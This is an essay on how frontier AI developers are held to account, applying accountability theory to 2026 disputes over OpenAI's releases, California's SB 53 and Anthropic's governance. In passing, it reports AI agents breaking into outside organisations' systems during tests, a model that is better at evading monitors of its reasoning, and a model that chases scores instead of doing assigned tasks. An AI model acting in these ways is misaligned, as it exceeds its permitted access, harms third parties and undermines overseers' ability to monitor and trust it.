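# Accountability of Powerful AI Developers: Granted from Above or Won by Those Affected

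## What does it mean to hold an AI developer to account?

A few companies build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems, and their decisions affect people who had no say in them, including people who never use the products. The accountability of AI developers is the set of arrangements under which such a company must explain its decisions to someone else and can face consequences for bad ones. These arrangements vary widely. A company may appoint an oversight board and later dissolve it. A legislature may give a regulator the power to fine, and the regulator may never use it. A court may hear an injured person's claim over the company's objections. Whether the people in charge can take the arrangement away matters a great deal to anyone whom AI has harmed or put at risk.

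The companies in question are frontier developers, which train AI models at or near the current limit of capability. A model is the trained program inside a product such as ChatGPT. The main American frontier developers are Anthropic (maker of Claude), Google (Gemini), Meta, OpenAI (ChatGPT) and xAI (Grok). Leaders of all five signed a voluntary accord on AI safety with President Trump in September 2026, according to CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*.

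The subject became pressing that year because the companies' own AI agents, models that carry out tasks on computers with little supervision, got into outside systems without authorisation. In July, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the AI platform Hugging Face. Anthropic then searched its own records and found four cases in which Claude models had entered the systems of real organisations. cash.ch's *Kalifornien verklagt OpenAI wegen Hacking-Attacken* reports that models from Google and Meta also carried out intrusions during tests. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the industry must improve its models more slowly. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI agreed with him, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said the direction was right. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) concludes from these statements that each company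 can slow itself but not the others, so nobody is in a position to refuse.

### Actor, forum, consequence

People use "accountability" for almost any good quality in an institution, which makes it hard to tell whether a given institution has it. In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, a 2007 article about the European Union, the Dutch public-administration scholar Mark Bovens complained that the word had come to resemble "a dustbin filled with good intentions". He proposed a narrow definition of accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor is the person or organisation whose conduct is in question, and the forum is whoever receives the account, such as a superior, a court, a parliament, an auditor or even a journalist. The actor must inform the forum about its conduct and justify it. The forum can then question the actor and pass judgement, and the actor may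 face consequences.

Scholars have disagreed about whether consequences belong in the definition of accountability, since one could hold that reporting and debate are enough. Bovens includes them because the possibility of a sanction separates being held to account from merely handing over information. But his definition says only that the actor "may" face consequences, so the forum need not actually punish anyone. He counts fines, court orders and ruinous publicity as consequences, as well as a veto by which the forum blocks or amends a decision. Someone other than the forum may also impose them. An ombudsman, for example, usually investigates and recommends, and leaves it to parliament to press the minister.

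Bovens had public bodies in mind, but little in the definition depends on that, and *Can AI be Accountable?* (Kun, 2025) applies it to AI. Kun's historical example is Magna Carta, the English charter of 1215. It allowed any four of twenty-five elected barons to bring a complaint to the king and demand redress, and the barons could back the demand with military force. Kun concludes that there is no accountability without a sanction.

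Other writers on AI use "accountability" in conflicting ways. Lechterman (2021), in *The Concept of Accountability in AI Ethics and Governance*, found that some mean blame for a past event, some mean what a delegate owes to whoever assigned it a task, and some mean the virtue of being generally ready to answer for oneself. Some apply the word to companies and others to the software, often without noticing that they mean different things. Kun, for instance, often treats the AI itself as the accountable party. Percy and d'Avila Garcez (2026), in *The AI Accountability Ecosystem in the Era of Large Language Models*, spread accountability along the whole supply chain, down to the end user. *LAAF* (2026), a framework for applications built on language models, uses "answerability" for the entire accountability relationship.

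From here on, accountability has Bovens's meaning, and the actor is the company. Answerability means only the duty to inform and explain, which falls short of accountability when no consequence can follow. Treating the company as one actor avoids the problem of many hands, which is the difficulty outsiders have in finding out which committee or engineer contributed what. But it also means that no particular person has to answer, which is why Rosenbacke and colleagues want a named person on every consequential decision.

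The definition leaves open who deserves to be a forum. The political scientists Ruth Grant and Robert Keohane give two rival answers: those who entrusted the actor with power, and those its actions affect.

### A disputed release

On 5 February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software. It was the first model the company rated "High" for cybersecurity risk under its Preparedness Framework, an internal rulebook. OpenAI had promised in the framework not to release such a model without safeguards, according to Fortune (2026). It did put some in place, and its *Cyber Safety* page describes training the model to refuse plainly malicious requests and sending suspicious traffic to a less capable model.

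The dispute was over a separate set of safeguards against the model deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding what it can do. OpenAI read its framework as requiring these safeguards only when a model combined high cyber risk with long-range autonomy, the ability to work alone for long periods. It said it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy. It ran proxy tests, consulted its internal experts, and concluded that the model had not shown this ability and did not need the extra safeguards.

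Accountability includes a duty to explain. California's SB 53, a law in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework, and forbids them to make misleading statements about their compliance. OpenAI explained its release of GPT‑5.3‑Codex in the *GPT‑5.3‑Codex System Card* (2026), a report on the model's tests and safeguards that also set out how the company interpreted its own rule.

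The Midas Project, a watchdog group, questioned OpenAI's compliance. It argued that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model already led benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously, so the company could not prove that the new one lacked autonomy. The group added that if the rule was unclear, OpenAI should have clarified it before the release. Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* that the company was confident it had complied, though it conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous". OpenAI gave this reply to a magazine and had no duty to answer the Midas Project.

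At the stage of judgement, the Midas Project had reached its own verdict, but the state's attorney general enforces SB 53. Skadden's *Landmark California AI Safety Legislation May Serve as a Model* (2025), a law firm's summary, lists civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation. When Nolan asked the attorney general's office about an investigation, it would neither confirm nor deny one.

OpenAI was accountable to the attorney general for this release, at least on paper, since a penalty was possible whether or not one ever came. It was barely accountable to the Midas Project. The group could embarrass OpenAI, and Bovens counts bad publicity as a consequence, but it could not compel an answer or impose anything. To reach someone who could, it had to go through an official who was free to do nothing and to keep silent about it.

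The standard was weak as well. Lechterman argues that holding someone to account can show whether they complied with a norm but cannot supply the norm. Here OpenAI wrote the rule, admitted that it was ambiguous, and interpreted it. Tyler Johnston, the founder of the Midas Project, said that SB 53 requires companies to do little more than adopt a voluntary plan of their choice and be honest about it. A more energetic attorney general would still have had only OpenAI's own plan to enforce. OpenAI's reading of that plan may well be correct, but when the dispute broke out, no outsider with the power to settle it was required to do so.

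### Where the process stops

Publishing information does not by itself make a developer accountable. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026 with a long safety report, the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026). In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the blogger thezvi highlighted OpenAI's own finding that, in some tests, the new model was better than GPT-6 Astra at evading monitors that read a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. The blogger remarked that OpenAI did not seem to have any plan to fix this. This is a fair point, but OpenAI can choose whether to respond. For this reason, Bovens does not equate transparency with accountability. Published facts help a forum do its work, but someone in particular must scrutinise them, and the actor must answer to that person or body.

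A critic with better evidence can still lack the power to impose consequences. The security company Gray Swan tests leading models and ranks them. In its results, as reported in Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores*, Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash chased a high score instead of doing the assigned task at a rate of 62.8%, compared with 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra. Customers and Google may care about that, but Gray Swan has no power to fine Google or hold back a model. Rosenbacke and colleagues draw the same boundary for records of who decided what. They argue that a record gives answerability, and becomes part of accountability only when a poor explanation can lead to correction, redress or sanction.

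A state's chief law officer has legal power to demand answers that a blogger lacks. At the end of September 2026, California Attorney General Rob Bonta announced that he had served OpenAI with a subpoena, a legal demand for information, about incidents involving its models (*As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). He sued the company in November. *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports his claim that OpenAI knowingly developed and tested advanced models without adequate safeguards. But a lawsuit only asks for a judgement, which a court has to make.

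### Contestability and inspectability

A decision or institution is contestable if outsiders can challenge it and must receive an answer that can change the outcome. Inspectability is the degree to which outsiders can obtain and verify the facts about a developer's models, tests, incidents and decisions.

Technical research on contestability mostly concerns decisions that software makes about one person, such as refusing a loan. *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (2026) distinguishes contesting a decision from seeking recourse. An applicant contests a refusal by saying it was wrong, whereas one who seeks recourse accepts it as correct and wants to know what to change to get the loan next time. The same distinction applies to AI developers. A release is contestable only if outsiders can argue that the company should not have made it and get a ruling on that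 argument.

*Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) gives a demanding list of what such a challenge needs in practice. People must know that they can complain, and how. An impartial body must review the matter again, and the company must not get to choose whether that body has jurisdiction. The reviewers must have a right of access to the record that nobody can bargain away, and their decision must be able to lead to a remedy. The need for the record shows how contestability depends on inspectability. The Midas Project argued from an older model's benchmark results, while OpenAI relied on the judgement of its in-house experts, which the group could not examine. A challenger in that position can raise a doubt but will struggle to prove a breach.

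Being able to inspect an AI system is not enough for accountability if people have no right to challenge it. *Between Niti and Nyaya* (2026) cites a study of the Canadian federal government's public register of its AI systems, which concluded that the register lets people see the systems but gives them no way to contest their use.

SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes a more favourable case. SecureBio, which tests models for their potential to help with biological attacks, received access on 26 October 2026, about three weeks before the public release. With OpenAI's separate biological filters switched off, an early variant of the model rarely refused requests in a test about evading screening. Versions with the full safeguards refused throughout. SecureBio reported the problem, and OpenAI supplied an updated variant that refused every request in the test.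 Inspection changed the model before release, but this depended on OpenAI letting the testers in and choosing to act on what they found. Other organisations choose differently. *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* (2026) analysed 43 cases in which affected people made demands of those responsible for AI, and found that the targets often used a range of strategies to limit their accountability.

### After the fact, or in time to stop it

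Bovens insists that accountability happens after the fact, when actors account to a forum for what they have done. He does not count consultation beforehand as accountability, because it lacks justification, judgement and consequences. A prior check is a power to stop or change a decision before it takes effect. Bovens would class most such powers as "control", a wider category that also includes orders, laws and financial incentives.

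Accountability and control can overlap. A company that expects a fine next year may behave better this year, so accountability for old decisions shapes new ones. A regulator that made a developer justify a planned release, and could then veto it, would be both holding the company to account for its plan and controlling the release. But the distinction matters when harm is hard to undo, because a fine can punish a bad release and perhaps deter the next but cannot reverse the damage. Rosenbacke and colleagues therefore define control as the ability to detect a problem, challenge the decision and intervene while intervention can still change the outcome.

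Developers do check their own models before releasing them, but the company that runs the review is also the one that wants to release the model. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes a safety review that a model must pass before it moves from research to employee use, and again before public release. An internal advisory group may review these decisions, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee them. OpenAI says that these checks slow its releases, and it held back one model, GPT-6.1 Astra, when it needed more time to meet its safety standards.

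In the autumn of 2026, little outside the companies matched this. Rosenbacke and colleagues, writing in October, found no laboratory that had described who outside it could stop anything. Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, was trying to create such a power through the courts. He had asked for a temporary injunction to keep OpenAI from continuing its work on frontier models without third-party oversight, according to Tom's Hardware's *California subpoenas OpenAI over rogue AI agents conducting hacking attacks*.

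## Who is entitled to call developers to account?

When the Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking California law, a statute gave the state's attorney general, but not the group, the power to demand an explanation. Someone without that power may still deserve an account. Grant and Keohane (2005), in *Accountability and Abuses of Power in World Politics*, describe two theories of who deserves one.

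### Delegation and participation

On the delegation model, the powerful answer to the people who gave them power. People hand over power for a purpose, and it stays legitimate only while it serves that purpose. An official who exceeds the powers of the office, or uses them for something else, breaks the trust of those who gave the power, and they may call the official to account.

Under the participation model, those with power are accountable to the people they affect. The reasoning is that nobody else knows your interests as well as you do, or cares about them as much. When a decision has to be made collectively, each person should therefore have an equal say.

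Both models come in two variants, depending on how much discretion the power-holder has. A delegate may be an agent, who resembles an employee and fails by departing from what the principal wants. Or the delegate may be a trustee, who uses independent judgement and answers for whether they performed the duties of their office faithfully. Judges are trustees. A government appoints them, but a judge who bent the law to please the government would be failing at the job. In the participation model, the people may instruct the power-holder in advance, as in direct democracy. In the populist variant, they leave a leader free to act, then give or withhold further power according to how they like the results.

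The same conduct by an AI company can be acceptable under one of the four variants and not under another. A chief executive who is the investors' agent abuses the position mainly by acting against their wishes. Directors whose charter commits them to a public mission are closer to trustees and could disappoint the investors while doing their duty. Under direct democracy, the public would vote on whether the company may release a model. Under a populist arrangement, the company could release what it liked, and the public would decide afterwards whether to let it keep that freedom.

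In a democratic state, the two models rarely conflict because elections satisfy both. Voters entrust politicians with power and also live with their decisions. An AI developer's investors and potential victims may be entirely different people, and nothing comparable to an election connects them.

### How both sides can be right

Grant and Keohane's main example is the World Bank, which lends money to developing countries. Governments created the Bank and fund it, and the major financial powers control its executive board through weighted voting. Under the delegation model, accountability worked properly when senior officials such as the former chief economist Joseph Stiglitz had to resign after severely antagonising the American government.

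Many non-governmental organisations (NGOs) nevertheless called the Bank unaccountable because it did not answer to the poor people whom its policies affected. Bank officials thought the NGOs were less accountable, since nobody had appointed them, while the officials had supervisors and member states to satisfy. Each side was right by its own model. Agreeing on the need for "more accountability" would not have settled the dispute, because a Bank that answers to the US Treasury Secretary may well make different loans from one that answers to poor farmers.

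*Accountability in World Politics* (Keohane, 2006) distinguishes "internal" accountability, to those who delegated power, from "external" accountability, to those affected by it. Keohane thinks the external kind matters more morally, and that the real dispute is usually about "accountability to whom". The two kinds are easy to confuse with AI as well. A developer's executives can truthfully say they report to a board and demanding investors even when critics are right that the company answers to nobody it has put at risk.

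### Seven mechanisms

Grant and Keohane identify seven accountability mechanisms that operate in world politics. Hierarchical, supervisory, fiscal and legal accountability rely mostly on delegation, while market, peer and reputational accountability involve some form of participation. Each has a counterpart at a frontier developer.

| Mechanism | Who demands the account | What the power-holder can lose | Example at a frontier developer |
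|---|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical | Superiors within the organisation | Career prospects | An executive disciplines a manager who skipped a safety test |
| Supervisory | Another organisation placed above it | Freedom to act, or its leaders' posts | A committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board reviews a release decision |
| Fiscal | Funders | Money | An investor demands reports and declines to pay for the next model |
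| Legal | Courts | Anything from some authority to personal liberty | California sues OpenAI |
| Market | Investors and consumers | Capital and sales | Business customers move to a rival |
| Peer | Comparable organisations | Cooperation and support | Other developers stop sharing safety findings with it |
| Public reputational | Peers and the general public | Prestige | The Midas Project publicises an alleged breach |

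Developers are less well supervised than the table suggests. Hierarchical accountability applies to employees but ordinarily not to the person at the top. Funders and shareholders have power over the whole company, but Grant and Keohane see little reason to expect shareholders to object when a company profits at outsiders' expense.

Rosenbacke and colleagues have more confidence in the largest investors. Asset managers, pension funds and sovereign wealth funds own shares in nearly every large company, and those companies now use AI in decisions about credit, pricing and hiring. A fund that ignored a publicly named risk could not later tell the people whose money it manages that it hadn't known. This gives funds a reason to press developers over harms that would cost the funds money, but it does little for people whose injuries never affect a fund's returns.

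Peer pressure among developers is weak because they are competitors and none can bind another. Consumers have more influence over companies with famous brands, according to Grant and Keohane, so a developer that sells a well-known chatbot is more vulnerable to a boycott than one whose models run unseen inside other companies' products. The market mechanism counts as participatory, but only people with something to withdraw can use it, and someone harmed by a model they never bought has no purchases to withdraw.

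Legal accountability is the best form, because a court can bind a developer against its will. But it is narrow, since the court considers only whether the company obeyed the law. Grant and Keohane group it with delegation, but add that it has a participatory element wherever citizens can sue the powerful for failures of responsibility.

### Power that the public never delegated

Investors gave frontier developers money and the authority to spend it, and company charters set out what directors may do with that authority. The public delegated no authority to these developers. Hugging Face, for example, had not given OpenAI any power before OpenAI's agents broke into its systems, so the delegation model cannot explain why OpenAI would owe Hugging Face an account.

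Grant and Keohane regard this as normal for multinational companies, which were created without authorisation from anyone representing the world's population. They warn that people who think accountability arises only from delegation will overlook such companies. In the late 1990s, activists criticised Nike over sweatshop conditions at its contractors' factories. Nike had not necessarily broken any law, and the workers had not delegated any power to it, yet few people would say it owed them no answer.

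Public permission to operate is only a weak form of delegation. A defender of the delegation model could argue that the public delegates indirectly, because states charter companies and could forbid them to train large models. But a state that lets a company exist has not given it a task whose performance the state can judge. The permission also comes from one state, while a model's effects cross borders. Grant and Keohane observe that a government's accountability to its own citizens can work against the interests of foreigners. A Kenyan harmed by an American model, for example, has no vote in American elections.

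The argument that people outside the company are entitled to call developers to account must therefore rest mostly on the participation model. That model depends on what political theorists call the all-affected principle. In *International Non-Governmental Organizations, the All-Affected Principle, and Social Justice Organizations*, Rubenstein states the principle as the view that everyone significantly affected by a decision should have a say in it, and nobody else should. Theorists usually apply it to governments, though some extend it to private corporations. "A say" could mean anything from a survey to a veto, but the philosopher Philip Pettit's work on freedom suggests a more definite meaning.

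### Contestation as protection against arbitrary power

Pettit belongs to the republican tradition in political philosophy, which holds that a person is unfree when someone else has unchecked power over them, even if that power goes unused. *Digital Domination* (Hamilton 2025) quotes Pettit's three-part definition of such domination: one party has the capacity to interfere, it can do so "with impunity and at will", and the interference concerns choices that the other party is in a position to make. In the standard example, a kindly master never interferes with his slave, but the slave still has to live with the knowledge that he could.

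On this view, a developer that listens to its critics because it wants to, and could stop tomorrow, is in the kindly master's position, however good its intentions. Its critics lack "antipower", Pettit's term for reciprocal power over those who govern one's life.

Hamilton applies the argument to advertising and social media algorithms, which influence people deliberately, but it is harder to apply to accidents. Pettit counts interference as unjust only if it is a more or less intentional attempt to worsen someone's choices, and Hamilton's example of innocent interference is unknowingly taking a stranger's favourite seat on the Metro. OpenAI presumably did not intend its agents to attack Hugging Face, so the break-in may not count as unjust. However, OpenAI deliberately ran the tests, which exposed others to a risk they could not control. If imposing a risk counts as interference, the republican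 case covers much of what frontier developers do. Otherwise, the case for a right to an answer over accidents has to rest on the harm itself.

Pettit proposes contestation as the remedy. *Two-dimensional Democracy and the International Domain* (Pettit, 2002) argues that democracy needs two kinds of control because governments both overlook policies that the public's shared reasons would support and adopt policies that serve only a faction. Elections help with the oversights, since candidates compete to find policies that people want. They protect poorly against factional policies, because a majority can vote for its own interests at a minority's expense, and insiders can hide what they do between elections. To guard against factional policies, people need to be able to challenge a particular decision before an impartial body, with some prospect of success.

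Pettit compares the people to both an author and an editor: they write policy through elections and edit it through contestation. An editor controls what a newspaper prints in three ways: she can reject or change an article, writers who expect her objections censor themselves, and she shares responsibility even for the articles she leaves alone, because she could have intervened. If affected people had comparable power over developers, they would occasionally get a tribunal to block a release. More often, a company would drop a reckless plan because it expected a challenge. A release that nobody challenged would also have a better claim to legitimacy, if people knew about it and had a real chance to object.

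Pettit wrote about governments and international bodies, and applying his argument to companies takes a further step. A company does not claim to act for the public, so it is less obvious that it must justify its decisions by reasons the public shares. Requiring this seems reasonable when a decision imposes serious risks on people who cannot avoid them, but much less so for minor internal decisions.

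### From stakeholders to rights-holders

Laws on data and AI increasingly encourage or require companies to consult "impacted stakeholders", the groups a system affects. Kaminski and Malgieri (2025), in *Impacted Stakeholder Participation in AI and Data Governance*, surveyed such provisions in the United States and the European Union and found many of them weak. They describe how a company can consult a community under a voluntary risk framework and hear it object to the system. Because the law accepts following the framework as a defence, the objection may never reach the public or influence later rules.

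Kaminski and Malgieri want lawmakers to treat these people as rights-holders instead. A company can weigh a stakeholder's interest against its other interests and move on, but a right calls for an institution that will uphold it. Many affected people already have individual rights, such as a right to an explanation of an automated decision or a right to contest it. Kaminski and Malgieri would let groups use these rights together, and they suggest two ways of doing so:

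- **Thresholds.** If a large enough share of the people affected by a system contested it, regulators could require a new risk assessment and a redesign. A still higher level of contestation could lead to a recall.
- **Representative challenges.** A group could show that a system discriminates against its community or harms it in some other way. One successful challenge could then trigger new decisions for everyone in the same position.

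Some argue that a lack of complaints should not count as approval, because the people with the most to complain about are often in a weak position to do so.

These proposals fit a hiring algorithm better than a frontier model. An employer knows whom its software rejected, so a regulator can work out what share of them objected. Nobody has a list of everyone affected by a general-purpose model. The most important decisions, such as whether to train or release the model, also come before there is any output to contest. A group's right to challenge a planned release would have to depend on evidence of a specific danger to the group, rather than on a count of complaints.

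Mushkani, Berard and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, go further than contestation and argue for a "Right to AI", under which communities would help to set the objectives of AI systems and decide how much risk is acceptable. They use Sherry Arnstein's 1969 ladder of citizen participation, which runs from manipulation at the bottom to citizen control at the top. They report that AI projects typically inform or consult people at best. In Pettit's terms, a Right to AI would make affected people authors as well as editors.

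Rubenstein, writing about international aid organisations, warns that asking how inclusively an organisation governs distracts from whether it should govern at all. A developer that invites the public to help write its model's rules of behaviour may be doing something worthwhile. But it has kept the decision to build the model for itself, and the consultation may make that arrangement look more legitimate than it is.

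### Objections to giving the affected a say

Grant and Keohane point out that if being affected by a decision were enough to entitle someone to take part in it, everyone who buys petrol could join the deliberations of OPEC, the group of oil-exporting countries. The same problem arises with AI on a larger scale. Rubenstein proposes that people's influence over a decision should be roughly proportional to how much it affects their basic interests. On this view, a wealthy American corporation would not get a say in Mexican environmental policy merely because the policy might slightly reduce its profits.

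Proportionality works for concentrated harms. An organisation hacked by an AI agent has a stronger claim than a customer annoyed by a price rise. It does not work for a danger such as AI-assisted biological attack, which threatens the basic interests of all humanity. Grant and Keohane doubt that a global public exists in a form that could act. A right to contest decisions suits large groups better than a right to take part in every one, because a single well-founded challenge may be enough, though someone still has to bring it on everyone's behalf. It also spares people the "participation fatigue" that worries Kaminski and Malgieri.

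Whoever calls developers to account is likely to be an unelected campaign group, and such groups make mistakes. In 1995 Greenpeace campaigned to stop Shell from disposing of the Brent Spar oil installation in the North Sea, alleging that it contained 5,000 tons of oil. The campaign badly damaged Shell's reputation. Greenpeace then had to admit that it had greatly overestimated the amount, and an independent marine certification body broadly confirmed Shell's original figures. Keohane adds that NGOs heavily over-represent liberal professionals from rich countries, even when they claim to speak for the poor.

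These are good reasons not to let a campaign group decide what a developer may do, but weaker reasons not to let it bring a case, since it would then have to prove its claims to someone impartial. If Greenpeace had needed to persuade a tribunal before Shell suffered any penalty, the tribunal could have checked the figure. Reputational pressure alone requires no such check, which makes it less fair to developers than a formal right to challenge them would be.

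Another worry is that most people cannot tell whether a developer has tested a model properly. Grant and Keohane note that people often entrust officials with power because of their superior expertise, and Mushkani and colleagues accept that the need for technical oversight may limit participation in high-stakes fields. Kaminski and Malgieri reply that affected people's rights should rank above technological expertise. That claim is too broad, because a tribunal that overrode sound test results would protect nobody. It is partly right, though, because experts can estimate how much a model would help an attacker, but their training does not tell them whether people who gain nothing from the model should have to bear that risk. A challenger does not need to be able to build a safe model, but it does need access to evidence and to experts of its own. Kaminski and Malgieri warn that rules which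 show the evidence only to experts under non-disclosure agreements can leave affected people without either the evidence or experts of their own.

The objection from elected government seems to me the hardest to answer, and so it needs care.

An elected government can weigh the interests of everyone, including patients and businesses that would benefit from a model, while a challenger speaks only for those who object. Voters can also dismiss a government for any reason. Ferejohn (2007) argues in *Accountability in a Global Context* that legal and deliberative mechanisms in global institutions cannot fully replace this kind of political accountability.

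That is a strong argument for having legislatures set the standards that developers must meet, but not for letting only governments enforce them. Pettit (2024) describes how the Roman republic had many centres of power and did not treat elections as the only way for people to control the authorities. Elected governments also have the weaknesses that led Pettit to favour contestation: majorities can neglect minorities, and well-connected companies can influence officials out of public view. A legislature can write the rules for AI and still let affected people challenge a developer that breaks them.

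### Surrogate accountability as second best

Those affected often cannot impose any sanction, a problem Jennifer Rubenstein addresses in *Accountability in an unequal world* (2007). On the standard view, holding someone to account includes punishing unjustified failures, which the weak cannot do to the strong. Since inequality is unlikely to disappear soon, Rubenstein proposes a second-best arrangement meant to work despite it. Under this arrangement, called surrogate accountability, a third party sanctions the powerful on behalf of people who cannot do so themselves.

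California's attorney general acts as a surrogate when he sues OpenAI for endangering the public. He has money, lawyers and the power to issue subpoenas, which an injured individual would struggle to match. A campaign group that organises a boycott for people in another country is also a surrogate, but it has weaker sanctions.

Rubenstein thinks surrogate accountability is usually worse than the standard kind, though it has some advantages. With AI developers, the main drawback is that the people affected do not control their surrogate. The attorney general can decline to investigate, or settle on terms the victims dislike, and people outside California cannot vote him out. Campaign groups choose whose complaints to take up. In her later work on aid organisations, Rubenstein observes that people who try to "amplify" other people's voices still decide which voices to amplify. She does not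 conclude that outsiders should stay away, since they may have the skills to help or may have contributed to the problem. A surrogate is better than nobody, but the people it acts for also need some way to hold it to account.

### Three questions to ask of any mechanism

Whether accountability is granted from above or won by those affected involves three separate questions: who brought the mechanism about, who may invoke it, and who can end it. The same mechanism can be granted in one of these respects and won in another.

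Accountability mechanisms often have mixed origins. Kaminski and Malgieri trace the participation rules in AI law partly to communities that demanded control over policing and its technology, and partly to corporate risk management, in which companies use consultation to stay out of trouble. Mushkani and colleagues think that real participation emerges only when people organise and demand it. Even a mechanism won through pressure can be fragile. For example, employees might force a developer to create a safety panel that the company still has the power to dissolve.

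A mechanism may also let only a few people invoke it. Under Magna Carta only the barons could bring complaints, so most of the king's subjects had to rely on someone else. SB 53 similarly leaves enforcement to the attorney general.

Developers can end an accountability procedure much more easily if they can cancel it at a board meeting than if they must publicly persuade a legislature to abolish it. No arrangement is permanent, though, since legislatures repeal laws.

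A statutory right to sue can be both granted from above and won by those affected. Suppose California amended SB 53 to include a private right of action, which would let individuals or groups sue over a breach without waiting for a public authority. The legislature would grant the right, define who had standing to use it, and be free to repeal it. But affected people might have won it through years of campaigning against the companies' opposition. Once the law was in force, an injured person could take a developer to court without the consent of the company or the attorney general, and the company would have to respond. The claimant could still lose, and judges could interpret standing narrowly.

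If the same campaign had instead persuaded the developer to open a complaints office, the campaigners would still have brought about the mechanism, and injured people could still invoke it. But the developer could close the office as soon as it received an awkward complaint.

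## What becomes of the oversight that developers create for themselves?

Frontier developers have created oversight mechanisms that they can also shut down. Keeping such a mechanism is easy when obeying it requires no sacrifice, so the most informative cases are those in which obeying it would have meant losing money, time or a chief executive.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The policy set out AI Safety Levels, modelled on the levels laboratories use for handling dangerous germs. Each level paired a degree of danger, such as a model's ability to help someone make a biological weapon, with the safeguards Anthropic needed to have ready. If a model became dangerous before the safeguards were ready, the company promised to pause training.

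The policy had some effect in May 2025. Anthropic could not rule out that its new model, Claude Opus 4, needed the third level of safeguards, so it applied them as a precaution. They included tighter security against theft of the model and filters against requests for help with weapons. Applying them took effort, but the company still released the model.

The promise to pause had an exception from the start, and a later version added another. The 2023 version allowed Anthropic to loosen its restrictions in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state building AI recklessly. The October 2024 version added that Anthropic might lower its safeguards if another developer passed a danger threshold without equivalent protections, on the grounds that Anthropic's own contribution to the risk would then be small.

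Version 3.0, in force since 24 February 2026, dropped the general pledge. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The new version relies on Frontier Safety Roadmaps, which are plans for safety work, and on Risk Reports about the dangers of Anthropic's models.

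A serious argument for the change is that a developer that stops alone may hand the market to less careful rivals, which would not help the people at risk. Anthropic has taken a similar position with investors. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thezvi interprets the company's prospectus to mean that it will admit embedded evaluators on its own but will slow down only if the whole industry does. But a company with a comfortable lead can pause without losing it. The new version leaves Anthropic free to continue in a close race, when the temptation to cut corners is strongest.

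Anthropic could make this change without outside consent. Earlier versions required the company's board to approve amendments in consultation with the Long-Term Benefit Trust. California's SB 53 requires a developer that materially changes its safety framework to publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. People who relied on an old pledge can therefore find out why a company dropped it, but they cannot appeal to anyone with the power to restore it.

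### A trust that chooses directors

The Long-Term Benefit Trust is Anthropic's attempt to give people without a financial stake in the company some power over it. According to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*, the trust is meant to have five independent trustees with expertise in areas such as AI safety and national security. It holds a single special share that lets it elect and remove a majority of Anthropic's directors.

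More about the trust became public when Anthropic prepared to sell shares to the public. The National Law Review's *Anthropic’s S-1* reports that the company filed its prospectus, *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), on 26 October and amended it on 2 November. The amended version keeps the trust's power over the board majority.

The trust can order very little else. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that the prospectus denies the trustees authority over daily management and strategy. They also cannot dismiss the chief executive directly, according to NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* To stop a dangerous release, they would have to persuade the directors they had chosen, or replace them with others who would act. That could work in a long dispute about the company's direction, but it is slow when the release is planned for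 next week. The uses of this power that Anthropic has publicised are appointments. In April 2026, for example, it announced that the trust had put Vas Narasimhan, the head of the drug company Novartis, on the board.

Even the trust's board majority depends on the trustees' diligence in keeping its seats filled. loops (2026) found in *Anthropic's corporate structure* that the trust appoints four of the seven directors. One of its directors resigned in May 2026, and the seat was still empty in early October. That left three directors from the trust and three elected by shareholders, including Dario Amodei, the chief executive, and his sister Daniela, the company's president. The chief executive breaks ties, so in a split along those lines, the trust's directors would have lost to the management they were there to oversee.

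As far as Anthropic has disclosed, the trustees choose their own successors. The trust also receives advance notice of certain actions, such as the transfer of a sufficiently capable model, which gives its directors a chance to object. But loops notes that the trust agreement, which may contain further rules, was still unpublished in early October. When Anthropic announced the trust in 2023, it said that large enough supermajorities of shareholders could change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent, but it did not say how large they would have to be.

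Once the share sale is complete, a company owned by Anthropic's seven co-founders will hold one share with 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters, including the election of the directors whom the trust does not choose. Legal 500's *The Growth Equity Docket, No. 7* (2026) reports that the first confidential draft of the prospectus did not include this share. Anthropic added it later, with no expiry date, although it will lapse once most of the founders have gone. thezvi concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust.

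The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that Anthropic will also use an exemption from the stock exchange's rules to put Daniela Amodei on the committee that nominates directors. The trust keeps its own seats, but Amodei, a member of management, will help choose candidates for the board that supervises her.

The structure protects Anthropic from investors who want faster returns, but freedom from investor pressure does not make the company answerable to the people it puts at risk. Anthropic may still need the protection. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, reports that the amended prospectus lists $895.4 billion of commitments for computing power, which give the company a strong reason not to delay a product. Anthropic warns investors that its decisions may conflict with their financial interests, according to The Straits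 Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*.

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance shareholders' returns against a stated public purpose and the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct. Under Delaware law, however, only shareholders can sue to enforce that balance. Those suing must together own at least 2% of the shares or, in a listed company, shares worth at least $2 million if that is less. A hospital that a Claude model had hacked could not bring such a claim unless it and anyone suing with it owned enough stock between them.

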